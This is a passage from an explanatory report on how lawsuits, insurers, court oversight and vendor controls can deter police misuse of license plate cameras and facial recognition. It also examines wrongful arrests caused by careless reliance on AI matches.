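Schwartz is cautious about whether financial pressure improves conduct and calls the evidence sparse. Some police officials whose agencies bear costs told researchers that the costs motivate them to reduce risk, while others said they would do so anyway. Nobody has compared misconduct between departments whose budgets are hurt by payouts and those whose budgets are not, although her data on who pays would be a good starting point.

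### Whether governments respond to money or to votes

The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that making governments pay may not deter them even if the money comes from the right budget. A company that pays damages has less left for its owners, who can replace its managers. Elected officials do not keep the money a government saves, and they lose their jobs by losing votes. A payout therefore affects them only to the extent that voters care about it. In a city of 200,000 households, a $1 million settlement costs each household $5, which voters who want aggressive policing may be willing to pay.

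The last part of Levinson's argument does not fit every kind of misuse. No group of voters benefits when an officer stalks an ex-girlfriend, so even minor political damage could persuade a mayor or sheriff to act. The argument fits careless use better, because quick stops and arrests may be popular until one goes badly wrong.

Several responses to the Flock scandals look like reactions to voters. Stacy Jarrard, the elected sheriff of Lumpkin County, Georgia, first defended the cameras in comments that spread widely online. The public reaction then convinced him that they needed more safeguards, according to *Lumpkin sheriff shifts tone on Flock cameras after viral backlash* (Lupiani, 2026). In Hall County, where misuse cases reached seven, the sheriff cut the number of users from 124 to 24, required a criminal case number for every search and reduced data storage from 30 days to seven, according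 to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Another Hall County sheriff’s deputy resigns over Flock access; 7 cases total*. The ACLU of Georgia, which campaigns against the cameras, says that nearly 60 local governments canceled or declined to renew Flock contracts within a year. Some had other reasons, as Menasha's police chief did.

After bad publicity, the Hall County sheriff made changes about as strict as any a court might have ordered. This supports Levinson's argument, but it also suggests that towns where misuse gets no publicity may be less likely to make such changes.

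Levinson's critics reply that lawsuits can themselves create political pressure, partly because large payouts make news. The law professor Myriam Gilles argued in 2001 that the public learns about misconduct from suits, which also establish who was at fault. Margo Schlanger, who studied suits by prisoners, wrote that bad publicity from litigation can lead to firings, resignations and lost elections. In Los Angeles County, several years of large payouts over the sheriff's department led to a special commission to investigate it.

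Lawsuits also uncover facts that a department's leaders did not know or did not want to know. Norfolk won the suit against it and had no damages to pay, but the suit gave the Institute for Justice the search log, which showed that an officer kept typing "la la la la". A chief who reads about such entries can easily start checking for them. A case that settles before the two sides exchange evidence may reveal nothing.

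### Insurers

An insurer can demand changes from a police department that a victim cannot. Small jurisdictions told Schwartz that after a spike in lawsuits, an insurer may require new policies or personnel changes before renewing their coverage. She thinks these demands create stronger incentives than payments from a police budget do.

A 2017 article on the same business by the law professor John Rappaport describes insurers that review a department's written policies, supply training and press towns to get rid of officers or chiefs who cause repeated claims. Insurers do this to protect their profits, whether or not they care about civil rights. The pressure can work even when a town's leaders are not otherwise worried about money, because the town cannot safely run a police force without insurance.

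Much of insurers' power over a police department depends on the department's size. Suppose a town has ten officers and a police budget of $1.5 million, and a $1 million payout leads its insurer to double the premium from $60,000 to $120,000. The extra $60,000 a year is 4 percent of the police budget, or roughly one officer's salary. For a city that spends $1 billion a year on its police, the same payout is 0.1 percent of the police budget, and such a city often has no outside insurer. The vast majority of US cities and counties are small, so insurers can influence most departments, but not all of the largest ones.

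Insurance can also weaken deterrence, since the town no longer pays the judgment. It helps only if the insurer charges risky departments more or sets conditions for coverage. An insurance pool shared by local governments, such as the one in New Mexico, may do this less strictly than a commercial insurer because its members own it.

Insurers have less reason to prevent plate reader abuse than these examples suggest, because they respond to the claims they expect to pay. If a city is not liable for an officer's private stalking and may refuse to indemnify him, its insurer will rarely owe anything. Suppose an insurer covers 200 departments and expects one $250,000 payout a year from misuse of the cameras. Preventing all of it would save only $1,250 per department a year. The insurer would not pay for an expensive audit to save that much, but it could reasonably require departments to switch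 on an audit tool they already have. Careless use, such as a wrongful stop at gunpoint, is more likely to produce a claim the insurer has to pay, so insurers may push harder for rules on verifying alerts.

### Federal investigations and court-supervised reform

Since 1994, federal law has allowed the US Justice Department to sue a police department that engages in a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. The department first investigates, which can take more than a year. If investigators find a pattern, they publish their findings and negotiate reforms with the city. The city usually agrees to a consent decree, which a judge enforces with the help of an independent monitor who reports on progress. The judge ends the case when the police department has complied, which can take a decade.

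This kind of court order avoids two of the problems with damages. It does not require a victim who is willing to sue, and a judge can order a specific change whether or not the city minds losing money. The city still pays for the reforms and the monitor.

Tanaya Devi and the economist Roland Fryer studied what happened to crime after such investigations by comparing each investigated city with similar cities that the Justice Department had not investigated. In most cases crime fell afterward, including homicide. But crime rose sharply in a handful of cities, among them Baltimore and Chicago, where the investigation followed a death at the hands of police that had drawn national outrage. Devi and Fryer's main explanation is that officers in those cities suddenly did much less police work.

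The rise in crime does not prove that federal oversight caused it. A notorious killing can change how officers and residents behave even without an investigation, and Ba and Rivera found the same overlap of scandal and oversight in Chicago. Investigations that did not follow a viral incident are a fairer test, and they suggest that a department can face intense scrutiny without a rise in crime. Neither group of cities provides direct evidence on misconduct, which Devi and Fryer did not set out to measure.

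Other researchers have studied outcomes closer to misconduct. Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall found that departments under federal agreements faced somewhat fewer civil rights suits afterward. Li Sian Goh found that killings by police declined where a court-appointed monitor supervised the agreement. Both results suggest that court supervision helps, but the Justice Department picks departments in crisis, and a department at its worst is likely to improve somewhat anyway, just as an officer often draws fewer complaints after an unusually bad year. The number of lawsuits also depends on how willing residents are to sue. Killings are harder to overlook, but most departments have so few that random variation can hide an effect or be mistaken for one.

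A court order would suit a pattern of misusing license plate searches better than a single officer's stalking of an ex-girlfriend. Where officers routinely search without case numbers, as in Alexandria, a judge could order the department to reject such searches and have a monitor sample the log. Federal investigators also have a conflict of interest over some violations, since federal agencies were among those that benefited when San Francisco police ran searches for outsiders.

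The federal threat has become much weaker since 2025. In May of that year the Justice Department moved to drop its cases against Louisville and Minneapolis, which had already agreed to reforms. It also closed investigations of several other police forces and retracted findings published under the previous administration. It argued that such agreements take control of policing away from local communities. State governments can still seek them. Minneapolis remained bound by a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, and Chicago's consent decree resulted from a suit by the Illinois attorney general. Police chiefs now have reason to fear this kind of penalty mainly in states whose officials are willing to sue.

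### How strong the evidence is, and what a private employer would feel

The evidence that damages alone improve a police department is weak. Victims of an officer's private abuse often cannot collect from the city. Half of the agencies in Schwartz's study contribute nothing to payouts, and many of the others are insulated from the cost. No study has linked the size of a department's payouts to its officers' later conduct.

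Insurers and court-appointed monitors have a better record, probably because they tell the department what to change and then check. The evidence on insurers comes mostly from interviews, which can show that a town changed its policy or dismissed an officer under pressure, but not how much misconduct that prevented. The evidence on monitors includes comparisons over time and is the best available on harm, though it covers only a few unusual departments. An insurer's conditions therefore look like the most promising institutional penalty for a small town, and a court order with a monitor looks most promising for a big city. Nobody has tested either on misuse of a search tool. An insurer could run such a test cheaply by requiring audits in a randomly chosen half of the departments it covers and comparing the two groups' logs a year later.

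A private employer can lose its customers and go bankrupt in ways that a city cannot. Residents unhappy with their police can vote or move away, but they can't hire a different department. A victim who sues a private employer under vicarious liability also need not prove a custom or a pattern.

That difference is largest for careless use. If a private security guard detains the wrong person because he did not check an alert, his company can be liable for the first such mistake, even if its written policy required the check. A city sued over the same mistake by a police officer could cite its policy in its defense, though it would usually pay on the officer's behalf.

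When the abuse is deliberate, a company's position is closer to the city's. A bank clerk who looks up an ex-girlfriend's account may be acting outside the course of his work, so the bank can deny vicarious liability. The victim would then have to show that the bank itself was negligent, for example because it never reviewed who opened which accounts. Negligence is still easier to prove than deliberate indifference, because the victim need only show that the bank should have known of the risk and failed to take reasonable care. A company that holds sensitive data therefore has a reason to check its logs before the first victim complains, whereas a city is ordinarily liable under Section 1983 only after a pattern has formed.

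## Controls that employers and vendors can build into a tool

A penalty comes after the search, if at all. A control built into the tool can block a search or stop a series of searches early, even if the officer does not care about getting caught. The department sets some controls, such as who has a login, but others exist only if the vendor builds them.

On August 13, 2026, about a week after the Washington Post's investigation, Flock announced new rules for its roughly 7,000 police customers. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) sets out the main changes.

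| Control | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Case code for every search | Optional since July 2025 | Required by the end of 2026, except in emergencies |
| Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches | Optional since April 2026; more than a third of customers used it | Required by the end of 2026 |
| Lockout of users whose searches look abnormal | None | Automatic, until an administrator reviews the searches |
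| Default period for keeping data | 30 days | 7 days, but existing customers keep their current period |

In early December the deadline was still weeks away, and there appears to be no public figure for how many departments had adopted the required features. On December 2 Flock announced 391 job cuts, about 28 percent of its staff. It also promised another product against misuse "within weeks" but did not explain how it would work, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

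### Who has a login

In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, recommends that departments give access only to trained staff, on individual accounts that close when the employee leaves. Closing accounts could have stopped the former employee accused in Effingham County, Georgia. Flock made multi-factor authentication mandatory in August 2026. Requiring a second proof of identity besides the password makes it harder to borrow a colleague's login.

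These measures do not prevent misuse by authorized users. At the University of Georgia's police department, an IT employee ran 85 unauthorized searches about a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife. ABC News reports that he had administrative access but no authority to investigate on his own. A vendor could prevent this by offering technicians an account that lets them manage users but not run searches.

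Milwaukee's police department restricted access to its license plate reader database in stages. The chief said "a couple thousand" employees worked with the technology, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Flock camera use questions; MPD updates policy*. Within about two weeks of the charge against Josue Ayala in February 2026, the department had cut off most of them. TMJ4's *MPD cuts off most officers' access to license plate reader database* reports that only officers in "sensitive positions" in the Criminal Investigation Bureau could still search, and only in emergencies. Officers could later reapply with a supervisor's approval. At the end of August, the mayor announced a stricter rule. Jannene reports that only supervisors would have access, that they could search only in cases involving serious crimes, abductions, critical missing persons or drug trafficking organizations, and that other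 agencies could no longer search Milwaukee's data.

A rule like Milwaukee's takes access away from most potential offenders, but senior officers can misuse the tool too. The officers in the Kechi, Braselton and Sedgwick cases were a lieutenant and two chiefs, so all three might have kept their logins under the rule. The rule also makes detectives wait for a supervisor to run their searches, which takes up the supervisor's time.

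### The stated reason

The vague entries in the audit logs suggest that a box in which officers can type any reason for a search stops almost nobody. In June 2025, Flock added a filter to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related searches in states that prohibit sharing that data. The ACLU says that officers got past it by typing "hehehe". Flock then replaced the box with a menu of acceptable answers.

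A case code is harder to invent because it must come from the department's own records system. An officer with no open cases has no code to enter, but an officer with several can attach a real code to an unrelated car, much as the Utah detective did with a closed case. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* notes that Flock's announcement did not make clear how the system would stop an officer from lying. An officer could also lie about the offense to get around another new feature, which lets a city choose the offenses for which outside agencies may search its cameras.

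Someone therefore has to compare the code with the case file, as Atstupenas recommends. If entering a code takes ten seconds, officers would spend about 320 hours on the 115,578 searches in Atlanta's audit. If a supervisor needs two minutes to open the file and look for the car, checking every search would take about 3,850 hours, nearly two full-time jobs, and checking a random 5 percent would take about 190 hours. The ten seconds and two minutes are assumptions, but they suggest that checking every code would take far longer than entering them. Software could compare plates with case files automatically if the vendor connected the two systems. A supervisor would still have to review the mismatches, since a detective may have a good reason to search for a car that is not yet in the file.

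Requiring a case number has some value even if nobody checks it, because an officer who entered the number of an unrelated burglary will find the search harder to justify than one who typed "inv".

### Approval by a judge

The Institute for Justice thinks that none of these controls solves the basic problem. Its attorney Robert Frommer said that "judges with real warrants", not police officers, should decide when to search (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). The institute wants police to be required to get a warrant based on probable cause before they search a license plate database (Institute for Justice, 2026).

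If searches required a warrant, an officer who wanted to track an ex-girlfriend would have to invent a crime and swear to it before a judge. That takes far more nerve than typing "stolen" as the reason for a search, and the judge would read the story before the search. But the rule would need an exception for emergencies, and an officer could fake one. The software would also have to enforce the warrant requirement, or it could fail as existing bans have. Departments already forbid personal searches, and in several states they are a crime, yet officers ran them because the system let them.

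The police argument against strict limits is mainly about speed. Milwaukee's department agreed to tighter rules but defended the cameras, saying they help officers catch suspects faster than traditional investigation does (WTMJ, 2026). If a warrant took half an hour of an officer's time, Atlanta's 115,578 searches would need about 58,000 hours, a year's work for 28 full-time officers. In practice, officers would search much less. Some of the lost searches would be abuse or idle curiosity, but others would be quick checks early in an investigation, when police may know only the color of a car and lack probable cause. The retreat from drug arrests in Los Angeles suggests that officers cut back on legitimate work when rules make it risky or tedious.

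Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank in Washington, told Rankin and Lauer that a balance between privacy and crime prevention is possible but "more likely to come from department policy than company changes". One compromise would be to require a warrant only for a search of one car's movements over several days. Most stalkers run this kind of search because they already know the plate. Police could still get alerts without a warrant when a camera spots a stolen car. Flock says its system detected more than 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026, and alerts may account for many of them.

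### Flags and lockouts

Audit Assistance looks for searches "outside an agency's typical usage", according to Police Magazine. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) gives the example of an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. Another example is a burst of searches in the middle of the night. In August 2026 the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three former deputies whom his office arrested.

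Comparing searches with an agency's own habits works badly where misuse is common. If half the officers in a department look up friends, those searches count as typical usage. Like Atlanta's audit, the tool is also likely to miss a single search with a plausible code. Flock will not disclose the criteria because it says they would help abusers avoid detection. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the criteria. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project advises "a healthy dose of skepticism" and wants departments to keep human audits until evidence shows that the tool works, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*.

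Flock writes the software once for all departments, but each department has to investigate its own flags. The amount of work depends on which searches are counted as suspicious. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, or 11 percent, and some of those concerned homicides, stolen cars and arrest orders. Atlanta flagged 0.07 percent. Hall County's rate was about 160 times as high, and the difference probably reflects what the reviewers counted as suspicious more than how the officers behaved.

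A flag doesn't stop misuse until somebody acts on it, so the lockout is meant to suspend the user before anyone investigates. Langley's post promised it without giving a date, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's article described it as something the company was still considering. It could matter more than any other item on Flock's list, since many known offenders searched hundreds of times. However, the system might lock out a detective in the middle of an urgent case. Suspending a login doesn't reduce the officer's pay, so a department should find it much easier to defend than a firing.

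A lockout's effectiveness depends on the administrator who can lift it, and in some towns that is the police chief. Michael Steffman was the chief when he searched for Marci Bakely's car. Langley said he hoped mayors and city managers would press for regular audits or supervision by outside police. A town could also give a city official outside the police department the power to clear lockouts for the chief and other senior officers.

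### Audits after the fact

A department can review its log without new software, but many have not done so. Milwaukee had an audit function when Ayala ran his searches, but the department's chief of staff, Heather Hough, later admitted that officials had assumed it was "being utilized" and "didn't really understand the gaps". The Institute for Justice says its lawsuit against Norfolk showed how little an audit achieves when auditors are short-staffed.

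Critics also object that an audit comes after the harm. In Deer Park, Texas, an internal audit found that an officer had run license plates 165 times for personal use. The department suspended him for ten days, moved him to community services and added safeguards, according to Click2Houston (2026). A weekly review would catch misuse sooner, though a single search can be enough to find somebody who has moved to escape an abusive partner.

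Atstupenas thinks officers are deterred by the certainty that somebody will review their searches, not by the size of the penalty. He suggests auditing on random dates and looking closely at searches not tied to a case and searches for plates that belong to the officer, relatives or former partners. To catch searches for relatives and former partners, a department could keep a list of cars registered to its employees' households and flag any search for them. The list would miss most new acquaintances and many former partners, unless officers disclosed them.

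TMJ4 reports that after the Ayala case, Milwaukee built an audit that shows patterns such as which license plates officers have searched for most often. Such a list would probably have exposed Ayala.

### Public logs

Publishing the log lets victims and journalists check it, so catching misuse does not depend on the department's diligence or honesty. This control exposed both Ayala and Steffman. More than 1,500 agencies, about a fifth of Flock's police customers, publish their policies and some information on searches through what Flock calls a transparency portal.

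Since December 11, 2025, Flock's network audit logs have left out officers' names, license plates and vehicle descriptions, according to a police officer who answered a public records request. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes the officer's answer, which gave officer safety and active investigations as the reasons. Without plate numbers, drivers cannot look themselves up in the logs. The change weakened an outside check on the system four months before Flock launched a check of its own.

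The reasons for withholding the entries have some merit, since a drug dealer can look up a plate as easily as a victim can. Publishing the entries after six months would protect most investigations. It would also delay the discovery of misuse by six months, but the searches in Braselton went on for longer than that. Alternatively, the vendor could notify a car's owner once a case has closed, or once an administrator finds that no case existed.

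### Deleting old data

Storing sightings for less time limits what one search can reveal. If a tool keeps them for seven days instead of 30, a jealous officer who looks someone up can see a week of that person's movements, not a month.

But an officer who searches every week can still see all the data, because each search covers the days since the last one. The seven-day default retention period would hardly have affected the officer in Katy, Texas, whose alleged searches averaged about six a day. A shorter period would force officers who want a continuous record to search more often, which would leave more entries in the log. The ACLU recommends 48 hours. New Hampshire's law requires deletion within minutes, the law professor Andrew Ferguson told Security Management, so there would be almost nothing to search.

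Police cannot use deleted data to solve cases that surface late. Langley justified the seven-day period by saying that more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate take place within a week. That figure covers searches for an unknown car, such as a white minivan near a robbery, but not searches for a known plate, which are the kind stalkers run. For slower cases, Flock offers Evidence Mode, which preserves data for an active investigation and is free to customers who adopt the seven-day period. The ACLU worries that it could preserve everything an officer searches, including sightings of people nobody suspects.

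The new default also changes little for departments that already have cameras, and Flock's policy lets any department keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

### No independent test

No independent study appears to have measured how much misuse any of these controls prevents. Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its products, but that review concerns data security. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, is working on a study related to Flock. According to the ACLU, Flock's own evidence is that agencies identified more misuse after the audit tool was introduced. That does not show whether officers misuse the system less once the tool is on.

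Researchers could use the year-end deadline to test whether Audit Assistance deters misuse. More than a third of agencies turned it on by choice, and the rest have to follow. A researcher could count how often officers in each group searched repeatedly for the same plate each month. If the tool deters misuse, the count should fall in each group soon after that group's start date. The change within each group would be better evidence than the difference between them, because agencies that volunteered early may have been more careful to begin with. Researchers would need complete logs, with plates and user names, from the agencies themselves.

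### Cities that gave up the cameras

Some institutions concluded that no control was good enough. Lufkin, Texas, switched off its cameras because of the officer indicted on 100 felony counts, according to Jalopnik's *Police Officer Racks Up 100 Felony Counts Allegedly Using Flock Cameras*. The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that canceled a license plate reader contract or let one lapse between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026, excluding those that only paused their cameras or changed vendors. The anti-surveillance group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

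The 284 governments equal about 4 percent of Flock's police customers, so most still have the cameras. But each one that leaves makes the network less useful to the remaining customers. Richmond, Virginia, gave this loss of usefulness as its reason for not renewing.

Canceling a town's camera program ends abuse of its cameras and the logins that came with them, but it also ends legitimate searches. Officers elsewhere can still track residents who drive through a neighboring town that kept its cameras. Ferguson suggests that departments should forfeit the technology if they break the rules, although such a harsh penalty could discourage them from monitoring for misuse.

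### What prompted the changes

| Change | What came before it |
|---|---|
| Milwaukee cut off most officers, early 2026 | Prosecutors charged an officer |
| Lufkin switched off its cameras, summer 2026 | A grand jury indicted an officer |
| Flock made its optional controls mandatory, August 2026 | A newspaper investigation about a week earlier |
| Deer Park added safeguards, summer 2026 | The department's own audit |
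| Elgin, Texas, paused its cameras, September 2026 | The governor stopped state funding for them |
| Cumberland, Rhode Island, canceled its contract, October 2026 | Someone sued over a false arrest linked to the cameras |

The order of events does not prove why institutions acted, but officials often gave reasons. The Institute for Justice lists 30 cancellations for October 2026. Its entries mention public opposition or debate for 11 of them, misuse elsewhere in the country for two, and a lawsuit only for Cumberland. No court had ordered any institution in the table to pay for an officer's misuse before that institution acted. To that extent, institutions changed under pressure without legal liability.

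The law still played a part through the prosecution of individuals. Governor Greg Abbott cited the Lufkin indictment when he described a "crackdown" on the cameras in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune. In Elgin, about 200 miles from Lufkin, the police chief paused the cameras after Abbott stopped the funding, and he also noted the controversy over misuse, the Elgin Courier reports. Criminal charges that make the news can therefore push institutions to act. Counting only the operator's expected penalty misses this effect.

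Pressure on Flock affects more departments than pressure on one city, because a control that Flock makes mandatory applies to thousands of departments at once, including those that have never had a scandal. Flock also has investors and competitors, while a city that loses money can raise taxes. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) links the company's troubles partly to police misuse, which led some towns to cancel, though ABC News notes that Flock did not specifically blame misuse for the layoffs.

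The company could have done this earlier. Langley said executives held back because they expected state and local lawmakers to require the optional features, which did not happen. Adams told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen that officers would search out of curiosity, because they had done so with older databases. Isaacs saw no reason the system should not have required case numbers from the beginning.

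Isaacs also called it "completely backward" to depend on one company for safeguards that ought to be standard, and he wants the law to require them. Flock restricts searches by its own customers, the police, and other companies sell similar cameras. If a competitor does not ask for case codes, departments that find them a nuisance can switch.

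## Careless use of AI output: wrongful arrests and false court citations

An officer who tracks a former partner knows that the search breaks the rules. A detective who arrests an innocent man after a facial recognition match usually believes he has found the culprit. The expected penalty for careless use therefore has another factor, the chance that the AI's output is wrong:

*expected penalty = chance that the output is wrong × chance of discovery × chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty*

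Users act on their own estimate of the chance that unchecked AI output will cause an error, which may be far too low. Suppose one unchecked license plate alert in 50 leads to a wrongful stop, and one wrongful stop in ten leads to a suspension that costs the officer $5,000. Each skipped check then carries an expected penalty of $10. An officer who thinks only one unchecked alert in 5,000 leads to a wrongful stop would estimate the penalty at 10 cents. Doubling the suspension would raise that estimate to 20 cents, while convincing the officer of the true error rate would raise it to $10. These figures are assumed, but harsher penalties will generally do little to deter users who don't expect to be wrong.

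Employers and vendors influence that estimate. Employers decide how much training users get and how many cases they handle, and vendors decide how a tool presents its results. Facial recognition software compares a photo with a large set of others and ranks the most similar faces. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) explains that somebody always ranks first, even if the culprit is not in the set. A detective with no training may mistake the top result for an identification.

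### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the wrong party when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she wrote, the nearest human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organizations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, although control room design had contributed to the first and cockpit automation to the second.

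The usual reply is that users can and should check the output. An article on the legal news site Above the Law argues that AI does make errors, but that false citations reach courts because lawyers fail to catch them. The ABA Journal quotes a speaker at an American Bar Association conference as saying that the duties of candor and competence require lawyers to verify everything they submit.

Elish's objection is strongest where the user could not have caught the error with the time and information available. It is weaker for false court citations, because a lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes. Police work includes both errors that officers could have caught and errors that they could not.

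### Drivers stopped because of plate errors

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reviewed 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed license plate readers led police to stop, detain or arrest innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at people. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a camera misread a couple's plate and officers detained them at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the car. The list has since grown to 36 incidents, and the Institute thinks there are many more.

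Cameras caused only about a third of the errors in the 27 cases. In the others, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. In at least nine of the 36 listed incidents, someone had put the wrong plate on a hot list or left an outdated entry there, as happened before the Brookfield stop.

Penalizing an officer makes more sense for failing to check a misread plate than for acting on an outdated hot list entry. If the camera misread the plate, the officer can catch the error by comparing the alert with the plate on the car. If the hot list is wrong, the alert and the plate will match, and the officer can discover the error only by asking the agency that made the entry.

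Officers may also misjudge how reliable an alert is. Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, but a much smaller share of alerts can be right because very few cars are wanted. Suppose cameras scan a million cars, of which 100 are stolen. They will read about 93 of the stolen cars' plates correctly and misread about 70,000 plates in all. If one misread in 300 matches a wanted plate, the system will produce about 230 false alerts, or 71 percent of all alerts. The one in 300 is an assumption, but the resulting share matches that in Roseville, California, where cameras sent police 1,427 alerts over two years and 71 percent came from misread plates.

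Roseville's figure counts alerts, not stops, so officers may have caught most of the misreads before stopping anyone. Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the Institute found that regularly publishes data on such errors. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. Oak Park's oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation, and the village ended its contract in August 2025.

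None of the 36 entries mentions a penalty for an officer. They are only a sentence or two long, so some departments may have disciplined someone without the Institute recording it.

### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. At least three more cases are public: a Miami man described in a Washington Post investigation, a man in Kentucky, and a supermarket manager in Jacksonville, Florida, described in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). The error rate is unknown because nobody counts the searches or the arrests that follow them.

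Several people contributed to the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Someone fraudulently withdrew money from banks in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator sent a security camera image to a national mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and sent back her name. Detectives in three counties relied on the name and on their own comparison of the photos. None of them checked whether she could have been in Maryland, and she spent six months in jail.

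The detectives had no access to the original search and may not have known how unreliable it was. But they could have checked her whereabouts, and her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. The Washington Post also found that police had failed to take at least one basic investigative step in each of the eight cases it examined, according to CaraComp. Most of the departments had rules requiring officers to corroborate a match. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", according to a copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database.

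A false match can also bias the witness identification meant to check it. Yu and Wessler count at least seven cases in which police used a photo lineup that included the person the software had matched. The software had selected that person for looking like the suspect, and the others in the lineup looked less like the suspect, so the witness picked the same person.

Neither the ACLU's list nor the accounts of these arrests mention an officer who lost pay, rank or a job over one. Internal affairs investigators in Orlando cleared the officers who arrested Beau Burgess, according to Hoodline (2026). Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for a crime in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. His lawsuit, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), alleges that the city's police later promoted the lead investigator to corporal. It also alleges that they hired him even though another agency had once fired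 him and he later resigned from that agency after an arrest. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, face a $10 million suit and deny breaking any law.

A British officer did face consequences for using another kind of AI tool. While preparing a victim's personal statement, the officer uploaded interview transcripts to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the "most tear-jerking" version, to achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, and the police force took the officer off frontline duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. This officer may have been treated differently because the request was closer to abuse than to carelessness.

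### How a written rule can shift the blame

In November 2026 a federal judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who had allegedly identified him as a check fraud suspect from a facial recognition match alone. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling makes it harder for other officers to claim that the law on such arrests is unclear.

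According to the lawsuit, Florence had a written policy of treating matches only as leads. Such a policy strengthens a victim's case against a detective who ignored it, but the city can cite it in its defense. If nobody trains detectives in the policy or checks their warrant applications, the policy can become a moral crumple zone, protecting the department without changing how its detectives work.

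A victim can answer that defense by proving that the department did not train its officers. Whether police in Reno, Nevada, did so is a question in a suit over a 2023 arrest (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). Dillon has sued individual officers and three agencies, including the sheriff's office that runs Florida's statewide facial recognition system (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*). Suing the agency that operates the tool could affect an institution that disciplining the detective would not.

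### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Robert Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match. A thief stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit in 2018, and police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a facial recognition search. The search returned an old driver's license photo of Williams. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. The detective left these weaknesses out of the warrant application. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

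The police chief told the city's police commissioners that the detective's work was "sloppy", according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024). The same detective had already arrested another innocent man, Michael Oliver, after a false match in 2019, according to Techdirt's *Detroit PD Detective Sued For His (Second) Bogus Arrest*. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the mayor, when asked whether those responsible should face discipline, said the city would look at it. No outcome appears to be public.

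Williams sued the detective, the chief and the city in 2021. The city had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search, which strengthened the claim that the institution was at fault. Under a settlement of June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The main terms are:

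- Police need independent and reliable evidence, beyond a match, before they arrest anyone or hold a lineup.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The department audits every case since 2017 in which it used a match to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028.

There appear to be no studies of the settlement's effect and no public results from the audit. The ACLU's list includes three Detroit arrests, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since. Police elsewhere wrongfully arrested at least five people on the list between August 2024 and August 2025, so Detroit's record looks encouraging.

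It is weak evidence, though. There were three known arrests between early 2017 and the settlement, or about one every two and a half years. Even at that rate, there would be about a 37 percent chance of no new arrests in the nearly two and a half years since. Cases also take years to surface. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU added her to its list only recently.

In 2020 Detroit's mayor said that the protocols then in place would prevent another case like Williams's. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The chief opened an internal affairs investigation of the detective, ordered a review of similar cases and issued new policy directives, BridgeDetroit reports. The settlement improves on the 2020 protocols because a judge can enforce it and the audit looks for violations that caused no visible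 harm. If these wrongful arrests have stopped, the chief's 2023 directives may deserve as much credit as the lawsuit.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

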